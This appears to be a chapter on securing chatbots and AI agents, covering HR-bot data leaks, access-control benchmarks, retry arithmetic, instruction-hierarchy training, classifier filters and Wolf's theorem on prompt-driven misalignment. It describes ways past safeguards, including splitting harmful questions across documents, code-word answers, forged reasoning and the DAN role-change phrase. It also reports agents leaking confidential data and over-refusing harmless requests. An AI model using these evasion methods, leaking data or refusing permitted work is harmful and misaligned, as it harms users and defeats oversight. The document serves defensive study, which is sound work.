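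Oversharing became a familiar problem with Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's internal documents. According to a press report quoted by the technology news site Slashdot in November 2024, some IT departments had let all staff open the documents in their HR software because choosing individual users was more trouble. This caused few problems while ordinary employees had no easy way to find the files. Once Copilot could search everything employees had permission to open, some of them could read HR documents or an executive's inbox.

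Running the lookup with the employee's identity would not have prevented this, because Copilot was already working within each user's permissions and those permissions were wrong. If all 400 employees can open the firm's payroll folder, even the safest of the four builds will give Nadia the whole payroll, because the access check will approve every request.

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) tested how agents respond to plain questions about confidential data. An agent is a model that can take several steps with tools to complete a task. The researchers filled two simulated companies with invented sales and customer service records and gave agents tools to search them. In each company, they made 240 sensitive requests that the agents were supposed to refuse, for things like another customer's phone number or orders, internal performance figures and unpublished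 pricing strategies.

With the ordinary system prompt, none of the nine models refused more than 3 per cent of the time. The researchers then added instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. The table gives results for four of the models in single exchanges at the simulated company that sold to other businesses.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary prompt | Refusals, added instructions | Tasks completed, ordinary prompt | Tasks completed, added instructions |
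|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Even the most cautious model refused fewer than two-thirds of the sensitive requests. In longer conversations, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 62.9 to 47.9 per cent. The added instructions often made the agents worse at legitimate work, though Llama was an exception.

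These figures measure how often the agents refused, not how often data leaked. An agent that tried to find a phone number and failed would still count as not refusing, and most of the agents were bad at finding things. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But the test involved no tricks, so it is useful for judging a developer's assumption that a model will recognise confidential information by itself.

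*CI-Work* (2026) tested a different kind of oversharing, in which an agent has a legitimate reason to pass on some information but not all of it. Each of its 125 workplace scenarios contained four pieces of information that the task required and four sensitive ones that the agent should leave out. Violation rates ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. GPT-5.2 generated the benchmark and judged the results, so another judge might have counted violations differently. An HR bot could make the same mistake by mentioning Tom's pay in a note that his manager asked it to draft about his leave.

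Employees now also build such agents themselves. Human Resources Director's *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (2026) covers a September 2026 survey by Clutch, a business research company, of more than 1,100 full-time workers. Of these, 64 per cent had tried to build an agent, and nearly all of those had succeeded. The article reports that 49 per cent of agents had access to employee or HR data, though it is unclear whether this means all the agents or only those with access to company data. The figures rely on workers' descriptions of their own agents, and agents connected to several systems may have access to more than their makers realise.

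An agent that an HR manager builds for her own use may be harmless, since she can already read the payroll. If she shares it with the design team and it runs under her account, it becomes a confused deputy. The firm's IT department may not know it exists.

### How reliably models apply access rules

A developer could instead give the model the firm's access rules and the asker's identity, and have the model decide whether to release the data. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) is a benchmark that closely resembles Nadia's case, with a synthetic company database of salaries, departments and supervisors. Only the employee, the employee's supervisor and HR may see a given record. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) used the benchmark to put 10,500 questions to newer models, including honest requests, malicious ones and adversarial prompts. The benchmark grades a leak the same as a refusal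 to someone entitled to the data. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a firm could not use the overall score to estimate how many salaries would leak.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often models answered forbidden questions and how often they refused permitted ones. They used two large collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles, ranging from an administrator who could read everything to a junior user who could read very little. When GPT-4o mini had to check the permissions and write the query in one step, it refused 71 per cent of the forbidden questions on Spider and 76 per cent on BIRD. When one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the rules, those rates rose to 86 and 95 per cent, but more than a fifth of the refusals on BIRD were for questions the user was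 entitled to ask. Longer and more complex rules made every approach less reliable.

The researchers graded the models against correct answers generated by a short deterministic program, which compared the tables and columns in each query with the user's permissions. A firm could run the same kind of program in its product instead of relying on the model to check permissions.

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) warns that a model that scores well on ordinary database tests, where it can read everything, may do worse when its access is restricted. It may break the access rules or reject questions that the permitted data could answer.

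Newer models do much better, though results vary widely. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models as agents in simulated companies with records, email and services for finance or identity. One access check was removed from each company, so a forbidden action would succeed if the agent attempted it. This put the agent in the same position as an HR bot with its own payroll access. Each forbidden task was paired with a permitted one that had the same business goal, which exposed agents that avoided mistakes by refusing everything.

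GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in 99.1 per cent of the forbidden runs but left 15.8 per cent of the permitted tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided harm in 96.3 per cent of the forbidden runs, and Seed 2.1 Turbo, the weakest model, in 62.7 per cent. The scoring software correctly judged 266 of a separate set of 284 difficult cases.

In a follow-up with six of the models, Zhao and Lin removed the records that showed whether an action was permitted. The agents carried out the restricted action in 10.3 per cent of these runs, compared with 3.5 per cent when the records showed that it was forbidden. Most of the extra failures came from four privacy tasks. In one that depended on whether a person had withdrawn consent, the rate was 27.8 per cent with the evidence missing and 5.6 per cent with it present. In the other 23 tasks the difference was small enough to be chance. The HR bot may be in a similar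 position, with no record that confirms or contradicts Nadia's claim about the HR director.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a developer has made the HR bot so resistant that only one attempt in 200 succeeds, so p is 0.5 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the chance of at least one leak:

100 attempts: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

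2,000 attempts: 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent

The chance that at least one attempt has succeeded passes one half at the 139th attempt. Two thousand attempts would be a lot for Nadia to type, but the firm's 400 employees would reach that total with five each, or a script could send them all.

Attempts are independent if the result of one does not change the odds of the next. That would be roughly true if each failure were due only to the software's random choice of tokens, but it is false if success depends mostly on wording. Suppose one of 200 possible messages always works and the other 199 never do. A message picked at random still succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, but repeating one bad message 2,000 times will achieve nothing, while trying all 200 in turn is certain to succeed. Nadia may also lose her access after a few failures, which would end the series.

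For the same reason, putting a benchmark's failure rate straight into the formula would be a mistake. Astra's 99.1 per cent corresponds to about five harmful runs out of 561. With p at 0.9 per cent, the formula gives a 59 per cent chance of a leak within 100 attempts. But those runs covered 187 different situations, and the failures may have come from a few that the model handled badly every time. The benchmark also did not test an employee rewording the same request all afternoon. The chance of getting Tom's salary from a particular bot could be much higher or lower than that.

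This arithmetic doesn't apply when the lookup runs with Nadia's identity, because p is then only the chance that the model requests Tom's record. Even if p is 100 per cent, the payroll system returns nothing on any of 2,000 attempts.

### What averages give away

Authorisation can also fail to protect Tom when a permitted answer reveals his salary indirectly. Suppose the firm lets all employees ask for the average salary in any team, assuming that an average does not reveal anyone's pay. Nadia asks about the design team, which consists of her and Tom, and the bot correctly answers 62,000. The two salaries must add up to 124,000. Nadia earns 54,000, so Tom earns 70,000.

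The model followed its instructions, and the access check worked as the firm intended. In general, if a team of n people has a mean salary of m, anyone who knows the other n − 1 salaries can work out the last one:

missing salary = n × m − sum of the other salaries

The usual remedy is a minimum group size, such as five. This protects Tom from the simple calculation, but a user who can choose the groups can still compare two large ones. If the average salary in a department of 12 is 58,000, its salaries total 696,000. If the average for the 11 people who have worked there for more than a year is 57,000, theirs total 627,000. The newcomer therefore earns the difference, 69,000.

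Rounding helps more with large groups than with small ones. If the bot rounds to the nearest thousand, Nadia still knows that Tom earns between 69,000 and 71,000. In the department of 12, rounding could throw off an estimate of the newcomer's salary by as much as 11,500. The software could also add random noise to each average, but if the noise changes every time, a user can ask repeatedly and average it out. For most firms, the simplest solution is for HR to choose a fixed set of groups, check them once for overlaps, and let the bot quote only the averages for those groups. Employees then cannot get a comparison that HR did not think of.

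### Remedies and what they cost

The most effective remedy is to give the bot no access to the payroll. A bot that explains the leave policy does not need anyone's salary, and most employees can already see their own in a payroll system. This is less convenient for an employee who wants a deduction on her payslip explained, because she has to ask a person.

If the bot has to answer questions about pay, it should look up records under the asking employee's identity. This takes more engineering than giving the bot one powerful account. The payroll system needs a rule for every kind of access, including which managers may see whose pay, and someone has to update the rules when people change jobs. The firm should review its existing permissions first, because the system will enforce the bad ones too. A retrieval index can work the same way if it stores a list of permitted readers with each passage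 and the software applies the list before it searches. The software must also keep users' answers apart, since a cache that served Tom's saved answer to Nadia would bypass the permission check.

A narrower tool limits the damage when an access check is missing or wrong. In Pandya's test, if the chatbot's database account could have read only the table of departments, the chatbot could still have counted all 73 departments but could not have copied the table of people. Fixed lookups are safer than letting the model write its own queries, but they leave some reasonable questions unanswered. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends giving tools the fewest permissions they need and requiring human approval for risky actions such as sharing data. Approval takes staff time, and a reviewer who sees dozens of routine requests a day may start approving them without reading.

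The centre also recommends logging, as does the NCSC's David C. If the firm suspends an account after ten refusals, an attacker with a 0.5 per cent chance per attempt has about a 5 per cent chance of success before the suspension. This greatly reduces the risk at little cost. But it will lock out some honest employees, and the log becomes sensitive because people ask HR bots about illness, pregnancy and complaints against their managers.

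Classifiers and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's can make successful attempts rarer. They cannot protect salaries as well as an access check does, because the bot can still read the salaries and only a statistical judgement prevents it from revealing one to Nadia.

The easiest and weakest remedy is another line in the system prompt, which takes a minute to write. In Huang's test, it raised refusals from almost none to some, but often reduced useful work. It is still worth including, because it lets the bot explain politely why it will not discuss Tom's pay. But the firm should not count on keeping the line secret, and *AI Insights* advises against any defence that relies on secret knowledge.

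### When the leak is a personal data breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. Tom's salary is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. If the bot reveals it to Nadia, who has no right to see it, the firm has very probably had a breach, even though both work there and the figure stayed inside the firm. The definition includes accidents, so a breach can result from an ordinary question as well as from a deliberate attempt to override the bot's instructions.

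If the bot refuses or invents a salary, it discloses nothing to Nadia. The design team's average pay is a harder case. It reveals Tom's pay to the only other person in the team, but the firm chose to release the average, so a lawyer could argue about whether this was a security breach or a bad decision about what to publish.

The firm must record every breach. It must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of one, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the affected employees. A leak of all 400 pay records with bank details would almost certainly require notification, but one salary seen by one colleague who reports it immediately may not. These duties stay with the firm even if an outside supplier runs the bot, though the supplier must report a breach to the firm without undue delay.

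The firm will need to find out quickly who saw which records. If the bot used its own account and the developer didn't log who was chatting, the payroll log may show only that the bot read 400 records. The firm will then struggle to argue that the risk was low.

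## Defences in the model and filters around it

An access check can keep an employee's salary from a chatbot, but it can't stop the chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because the model learned chemistry in training and doesn't need to look it up. Providers therefore train the model to resist manipulation and run classifiers and monitoring around it. These defences also help developers, since many of their rules, such as a tutor bot's rule against giving away the solution, have no access check to enforce them.

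### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave the developer's and the user's messages the same priority, despite the markers that separate them. They proposed that the developer's system message should outrank the user's message, which should outrank anything a tool returns, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this order.

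The training needed two kinds of example, because a model that ignored its users would be impossible for them to override but also useless. For the first kind, a language model wrote a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The researchers put some parts in the system message and others in the user's message, and the correct answer still had to satisfy the whole request. This taught the model to obey a user who adds to the developer's instructions.

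For the second kind, a language model wrote a system message containing a rule, such as never to give legal advice, and a user message designed to get the rule broken. The correct answer was usually the one the model being trained would have given without seeing the user's instruction. Where no such answer made sense, the model learned to refuse.

Translation and summarising needed different treatment, because any instruction inside the text is part of what the model has to translate or summarise. The researchers added a warning that told the model to treat such instructions as data. They discarded the answers in which the attack still worked and trained the model on the rest without the warning, so that it learned to behave as if the warning were always there. When asked to translate into Spanish a text that contained an order to output a function call, the model without this training output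 the call, while the trained model translated the order. Goodside demonstrated essentially the same attack in 2022.

Resistance to attack improved on all the main tests, by 63 per cent for system prompt extraction. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30 per cent, although Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. Their examples of override attempts did include a user telling the model that it was now DAN, which makes this result a little less surprising. The trained model also more often refused harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system message. Writing the order of priority into the system message worked much less well than training.

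Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's newer training set. It separates the provider's messages from the developer's, which makes four levels, and it defines the ranking exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Working down from the provider, let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

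The bot should follow a lower-priority instruction only if it can also follow every instruction above it. If the furniture shop's customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish, because it can do so without offering a discount. If she demands 20 per cent off, the bot should ignore the demand, because agreeing would break the shop's rule against discounts.

For the training examples, a language model wrote simple tasks, each with a high-priority rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a certain PIN. It also wrote a short program to check whether a reply obeyed the rule. Earlier methods often used another model as the judge, which a model in training can learn to satisfy without obeying the rule.

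A second language model, with no safety guardrails, attacked the model being trained. The attacker wrote a user message, checked whether it worked, and revised it until it ran out of attempts. The target model trained on the results, so the attacks had to get harder as the target improved. In some tasks, the system message said the password was not confidential, and refusing to reveal it counted as a failure.

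This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. In a more informative trial, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the models, let them keep revising their attacks, and offered a bounty, usually 510 dollars, to share among everyone who succeeded at a given task. The attackers beat the original model in 36.2 per cent of their assignments, averaging 33 attempts per assignment. They beat the trained model in 11.7 per cent, despite averaging 52 attempts. When a second copy of the model checked each reply for violations, their success rate fell to 7.1 per cent.

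The trained model did about as well as before in science and mathematics, but slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66 per cent of the time instead of 71. Training without the tasks that penalised refusal made the model slightly more robust, but lowered its helpfulness score on safety tests from 77.3 per cent to 61.3.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that this training set lacks conflicts between two competing tasks. For example, a system message tells the model to put the user's text inside a pair of tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A confused model edits the developer's instruction instead of the user's text. Training two models on such pairs improved their results on four other benchmarks, which contained kinds of conflict not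 found in the training.

A model that resists attacks from its users may still follow instructions planted in the text it reads. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separately tests how models handle users who contradict the system prompt and tool outputs that contradict the user. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) summarises the benchmark's results for 37 model variants and reports that a model could reliably put the system prompt above the user and still follow a tool output over the user.

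### Requests that break no higher instruction

By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had reported that the model scored 99.99 per cent on instruction-ranking tests. OpenAI generated the attacks in these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, so human attackers might succeed more often. By definition, even perfect ranking would not stop many jailbreaks.

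If someone asks a model with an empty system prompt for a nerve agent recipe, no higher-ranked message forbids the reply, so the ranking of messages favours giving the user what he wants. Wallace and colleagues noted that jailbreaks often do not conflict with any earlier instruction. The model's only defence is then the tendency to refuse that it learned in safety training.

One defence is to write the safety rules as a higher-priority instruction. Guo and colleagues added a safety policy to the system message for each type of forbidden content, such as harassment or personal data. Training the model to rank instructions cut the share of unsafe replies from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, and the model stayed about as helpful. The defence works only when the policy covers the request, because a jailbreak then becomes much more like direct prompt injection, which the model has learned to resist.

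### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI also trains its models to reason in text before they answer, and to use that reasoning to apply its policies. Astra's training included working through many examples of how the principles in the *Model Spec* apply to real situations.

A user might say he is writing a thriller and ask for the quantities in a methamphetamine recipe. A model that has only learned to refuse certain kinds of wording may comply because the request looks like fiction. One that reasons first can apply the rule against giving quantities, whatever the purpose, and offer a scene that leaves them out. It can also work out what a poem or an encoded message is requesting before it answers. This should help with shallow alignment, since the model has considered the request before it starts writing its reply.

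However, the reasoning is still text in the same sequence as everything else. In Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's experiments on role confusion, attackers put forged reasoning into user prompts and tool outputs, written in a style that led the model to treat it as its own. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, these attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against leading models. Reasoning also takes extra time and computing power on every request, including harmless ones.

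OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's training combined several new techniques, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from reasoning. They may also exaggerate the gain because, according to the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests to beat earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. To check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

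A second set of tests used attackers that could read each answer and adjust over several turns. When an attacker had n attempts, Astra passed only if all n failed, which is the right standard for a persistent user. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models on these tests as well. Even so, a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means about one cyber jailbreak in twelve got past the model. OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that surround the model in the product, and it relies on those classifiers to stop much of what the model misses.

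### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's version of such a filter starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules defining harmful and acceptable content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model uses these rules to generate many example prompts and answers. Rules on chemical weapons might produce both a student's question about how nerve agents affect the body and a request for a synthesis route. The researchers vary these examples, add a large pool of harmless text, and train classifiers to tell harmful content from acceptable content. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

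The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system needed 23 per cent more computing and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy.

They also found two ways past it. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking document, so that the prompt classifier did not flag it. The attacker could also have the model answer in agreed code words, which the answer classifier could not interpret without the prompt that defined them. Both methods made the model less useful to the attacker. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent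 in the other. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced the model's performance less.

Their first improvement was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This can reveal, for example, that a question about solving a riddle and an answer about mixing "ingredients" are really about chemistry. Running a larger classifier over every answer made the system use about 50 per cent more computation than the old one. They then used a classifier that needs little computation to screen every exchange, and sent only the suspicious ones to a better classifier.

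The final version does the first screening with a linear probe, which reuses activations the main model has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This method is closely related to research on refusal directions, but here the signal triggers a filter. In the researchers' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not block a whole answer.

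When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the software runs a full classifier and combines the two scores. About 5.5 per cent of traffic reached this stage in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them is more effective than combining two similar classifiers would be.

The researchers paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The first row of the table shows their reconstruction of the 2025 design.

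| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and convincing. If the reconstruction added the same 23 per cent as the original to the computing needed to run the model, the final version would add less than 1 per cent. Refusals also fell, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but most of that drop came before the new design, since the reconstruction already refused only 0.073 per cent.

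The evidence on security is weaker. At the old design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, attackers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries. If discoveries occurred at random, they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so luck could explain the final version's result. The comparison also mixes different protected models and, in later rounds, different questions and bounties. No one in the programme found one technique that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final version. The two-stage version also passed this test, but experts outside the bounty programme broke it using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

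### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

Harmful requests blocked: 0.99 × 100 = 99

Harmless requests blocked: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

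Only 99 of the 10,098 blocked requests are harmful, or about 1 per cent. In general, if a share h of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share c of those and a share f of the harmless ones, then:

share of blocks that are correct = c × h / (c × h + f × (1 − h))

Catching the last harmful request would barely change the share of blocks that are correct, which depends far more on how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless requests. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of them, similar to the total share refused by Cunningham's final version, it would block about 500 harmless requests, and 17 per cent of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

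This also explains why two stages are useful. Suppose the first stage passes 55,000 suspicious requests to the second, including all 100 harmful ones. A second stage with the original error rates would block 99 harmful requests and 549 harmless ones, so about 15 per cent of its blocks would be correct instead of 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the second stage does not repeat the first stage's mistakes, so it helps that Cunningham's probe and classifier give different results on some requests.

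A filter can be worth using even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. It depends on what a missed request could lead to and how much a wrongly blocked user loses. Blocking 9,999 harmless requests to stop 99 requests for rude poems would be absurd, but it might be worthwhile to stop 99 requests for help making nerve agents.

Refusals of harmless requests also affect some users more than others. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's published test results, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so a security researcher could see several in a week while a user who asks for recipes may never see one.

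### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. Cybersecurity is especially difficult to filter because a company that wants to fix its software has to look for the same flaws that a criminal would exploit. Anthropic therefore trained its cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

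| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
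| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The classifier must block or allow each request based on these categories, and it will misclassify some requests near the boundary. Anthropic set the boundary cautiously, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls the harmless and low-risk requests blocked as a result the "safety margin", and it gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models.

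Suppose a wider margin raises the share of harmful requests caught in the earlier example from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but also raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1 to 3 per cent. In every million requests, the classifier then stops about one more harmful request and blocks nearly 20,000 more harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a provider would accept a wider margin only for serious dangers. Anthropic varies its caution with the model. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyberattacks than Mythos 5, the unrestricted version of Fable 5, and Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

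Fable 5 also makes a block less disruptive for the user. When the classifier flags a request, the software sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Someone whose ordinary coding question is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though probably a worse one. An attacker gets a response from a less capable model, which has its own safety training.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government had it suspended over a jailbreak. Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new ones. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during everyday programming.

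### Complaints, and what the providers answered

Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, and *Grounded*, an article on the model's first week, describes reports of it refusing innocuous prompts. Developers were angrier about a hidden safeguard. If the system classified a user as developing advanced language models, it gave a weaker answer without notifying them. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page system card, and developers noticed within hours. Nathan Lambert, whose book on reinforcement learning from human feedback describes how safety training works, called it "appalling".

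Anthropic apologised within two days, called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to tell users whenever an older model handled their request, but it kept the restriction. The change log in Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, records the switch to an Opus model.

The developers had a good case, because a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may rely on it in their work. One argument for secrecy is that an attacker can learn from a visible block what to change before trying again. That argument is much stronger when the user is seeking a weapon than when the user is a programmer working on language models.

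Anthropic responds to the wider complaint by saying that it would prefer to allow many of the requests in the safety margin, and that it can adjust the margin later. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI similarly warned that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI also reports that Astra itself refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. The model and the filters around it make separate decisions, so the filters can still block harmless requests that the model would answer.

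### Monitoring and trusted users

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss someone who spreads a harmful project over many conversations. OpenAI therefore also looks for misuse after the fact, and it has begun monitoring a wider range of activity by high-risk users. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra itself refuses a broader range of cyber requests from that account. This does less damage than a ban would if the assessment is wrong.

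Looking at whole accounts also helps with the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, one flag was only about 1 per cent likely to be correct. But if false flags occur independently at a rate of 1 per cent, a harmless user who sends 20 requests has only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting three or more. An attacker who makes 20 harmful requests will almost certainly get more than three. A provider can act on several flags from one account with much more confidence than on a single flag.

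False flags are not independent. A penetration tester asks for exploits all day because that is her job, and a classifier that misjudges one of her requests will probably misjudge the next. Counting flags would therefore make her look like a persistent attacker. She differs from an attacker in who she is and whether the system's owner has given her permission, but the text of a prompt can't reliably establish either, because anyone can make the same claims.

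Both companies have responded by giving selected users more access. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to follow for people doing defensive work. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a group of approved US organisations. This resembles the access check on the payroll, but it is less precise, because a provider that admits a security firm trusts the firm's staff with a whole range of dangerous abilities. The provider also trusts them to keep their passwords safe.

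Vetting also takes time and favours established organisations over independent researchers and small firms. Account measures do little against unvetted users if opening a new account is free. The provider then has to recognise returning users by their behaviour or ask for proof of identity, and asking for proof means collecting personal data from many people who have done nothing wrong.

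## Whether a chatbot can be made proof against its users

Training and filters make successful attacks rarer. The argument that no provider or developer can eliminate them has four premises:

1. The developer's instructions and everyone else's text reach the model through one channel.
2. The model learned to obey its rules from examples, so it obeys them only with some probability.
3. The user can retry and adapt.
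4. A general chatbot has to discuss dangerous subjects for good purposes, so its provider cannot ban them by topic.

If all this is true, some wording will eventually get past the chatbot's defenses. The premises are claims about current technology, and each is open to a reasonable objection.

### One channel for instructions and data

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a developer can specify in advance which is which. David C of the NCSC notes that engineers have dealt with other old flaws in the same way. For example, some ARM processors tag memory by its purpose and enforce the separation.

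SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after a decade of leaks, and are now rare because developers adopted better defaults, such as parameterised queries. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into everything without planning for prompt injection. This time there may be no equivalent fix. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could fix Hardy's compiler, but David C thinks they can only limit how often a model gets confused and how much damage results.

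Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data, and Microsoft found that doing so makes injection harder. But role markers already do something similar, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that these markers had much less effect inside the model than a passage's style did.

Engineers could also build the distinction into the model itself. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers. If it used a different conversion for the user's tokens, the word "refund" would have one set of numbers in the shop's instructions and another in the customer's message. Because every word would carry this label, it should be harder to lose than a marker at the start of a message. However, the model would still have to learn what to do with the label, and might learn this imperfectly, whereas a parameterised query involves no learning. David C similarly argues that current methods overlay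 a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

A perfect separation of instructions from data would do more against indirect attacks than direct ones. A database never needs to execute text from a web form as a command, but a chatbot is meant to do what its user asks. When the furniture shop's customer demands a discount, her message is an instruction, and labelling it correctly doesn't determine whether the bot should follow it. The same is true of a user's request for a nerve agent recipe. The impossibility argument could therefore hold even if its first premise were false, at least for jailbreaks.

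Other designs assume that the model will be confused and restrict what the surrounding software lets it do, as the payroll access check does. David C cites 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Such restrictions help much less when the answer itself is harmful.

### Wolf's theorem

The best-known theoretical support for the premise about learned rules is a theorem by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat a model as a mixture of two components:

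P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the weights, because the model continues the text in the manner of the component more likely to have produced it. A prompt that resembles the bad component's output increases that component's weight.

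The speed of this change depends on β, which measures how different the two components are. On average, each sentence taken from the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by at least e^β. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 3, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 20. The bad component's weight rises to about 14 per cent after four sentences, 77 per cent after five and over 98 per cent after six.

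The theorem also uses γ, a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds. For any small number ε, some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences this requires is at most:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

In the example, with ε at 0.1, this comes to about six sentences. If better training made the bad component a million times rarer, the figure would rise only to about eleven. This is discouraging, because even a huge improvement in the model's ordinary behaviour adds only a few sentences to the prompt.

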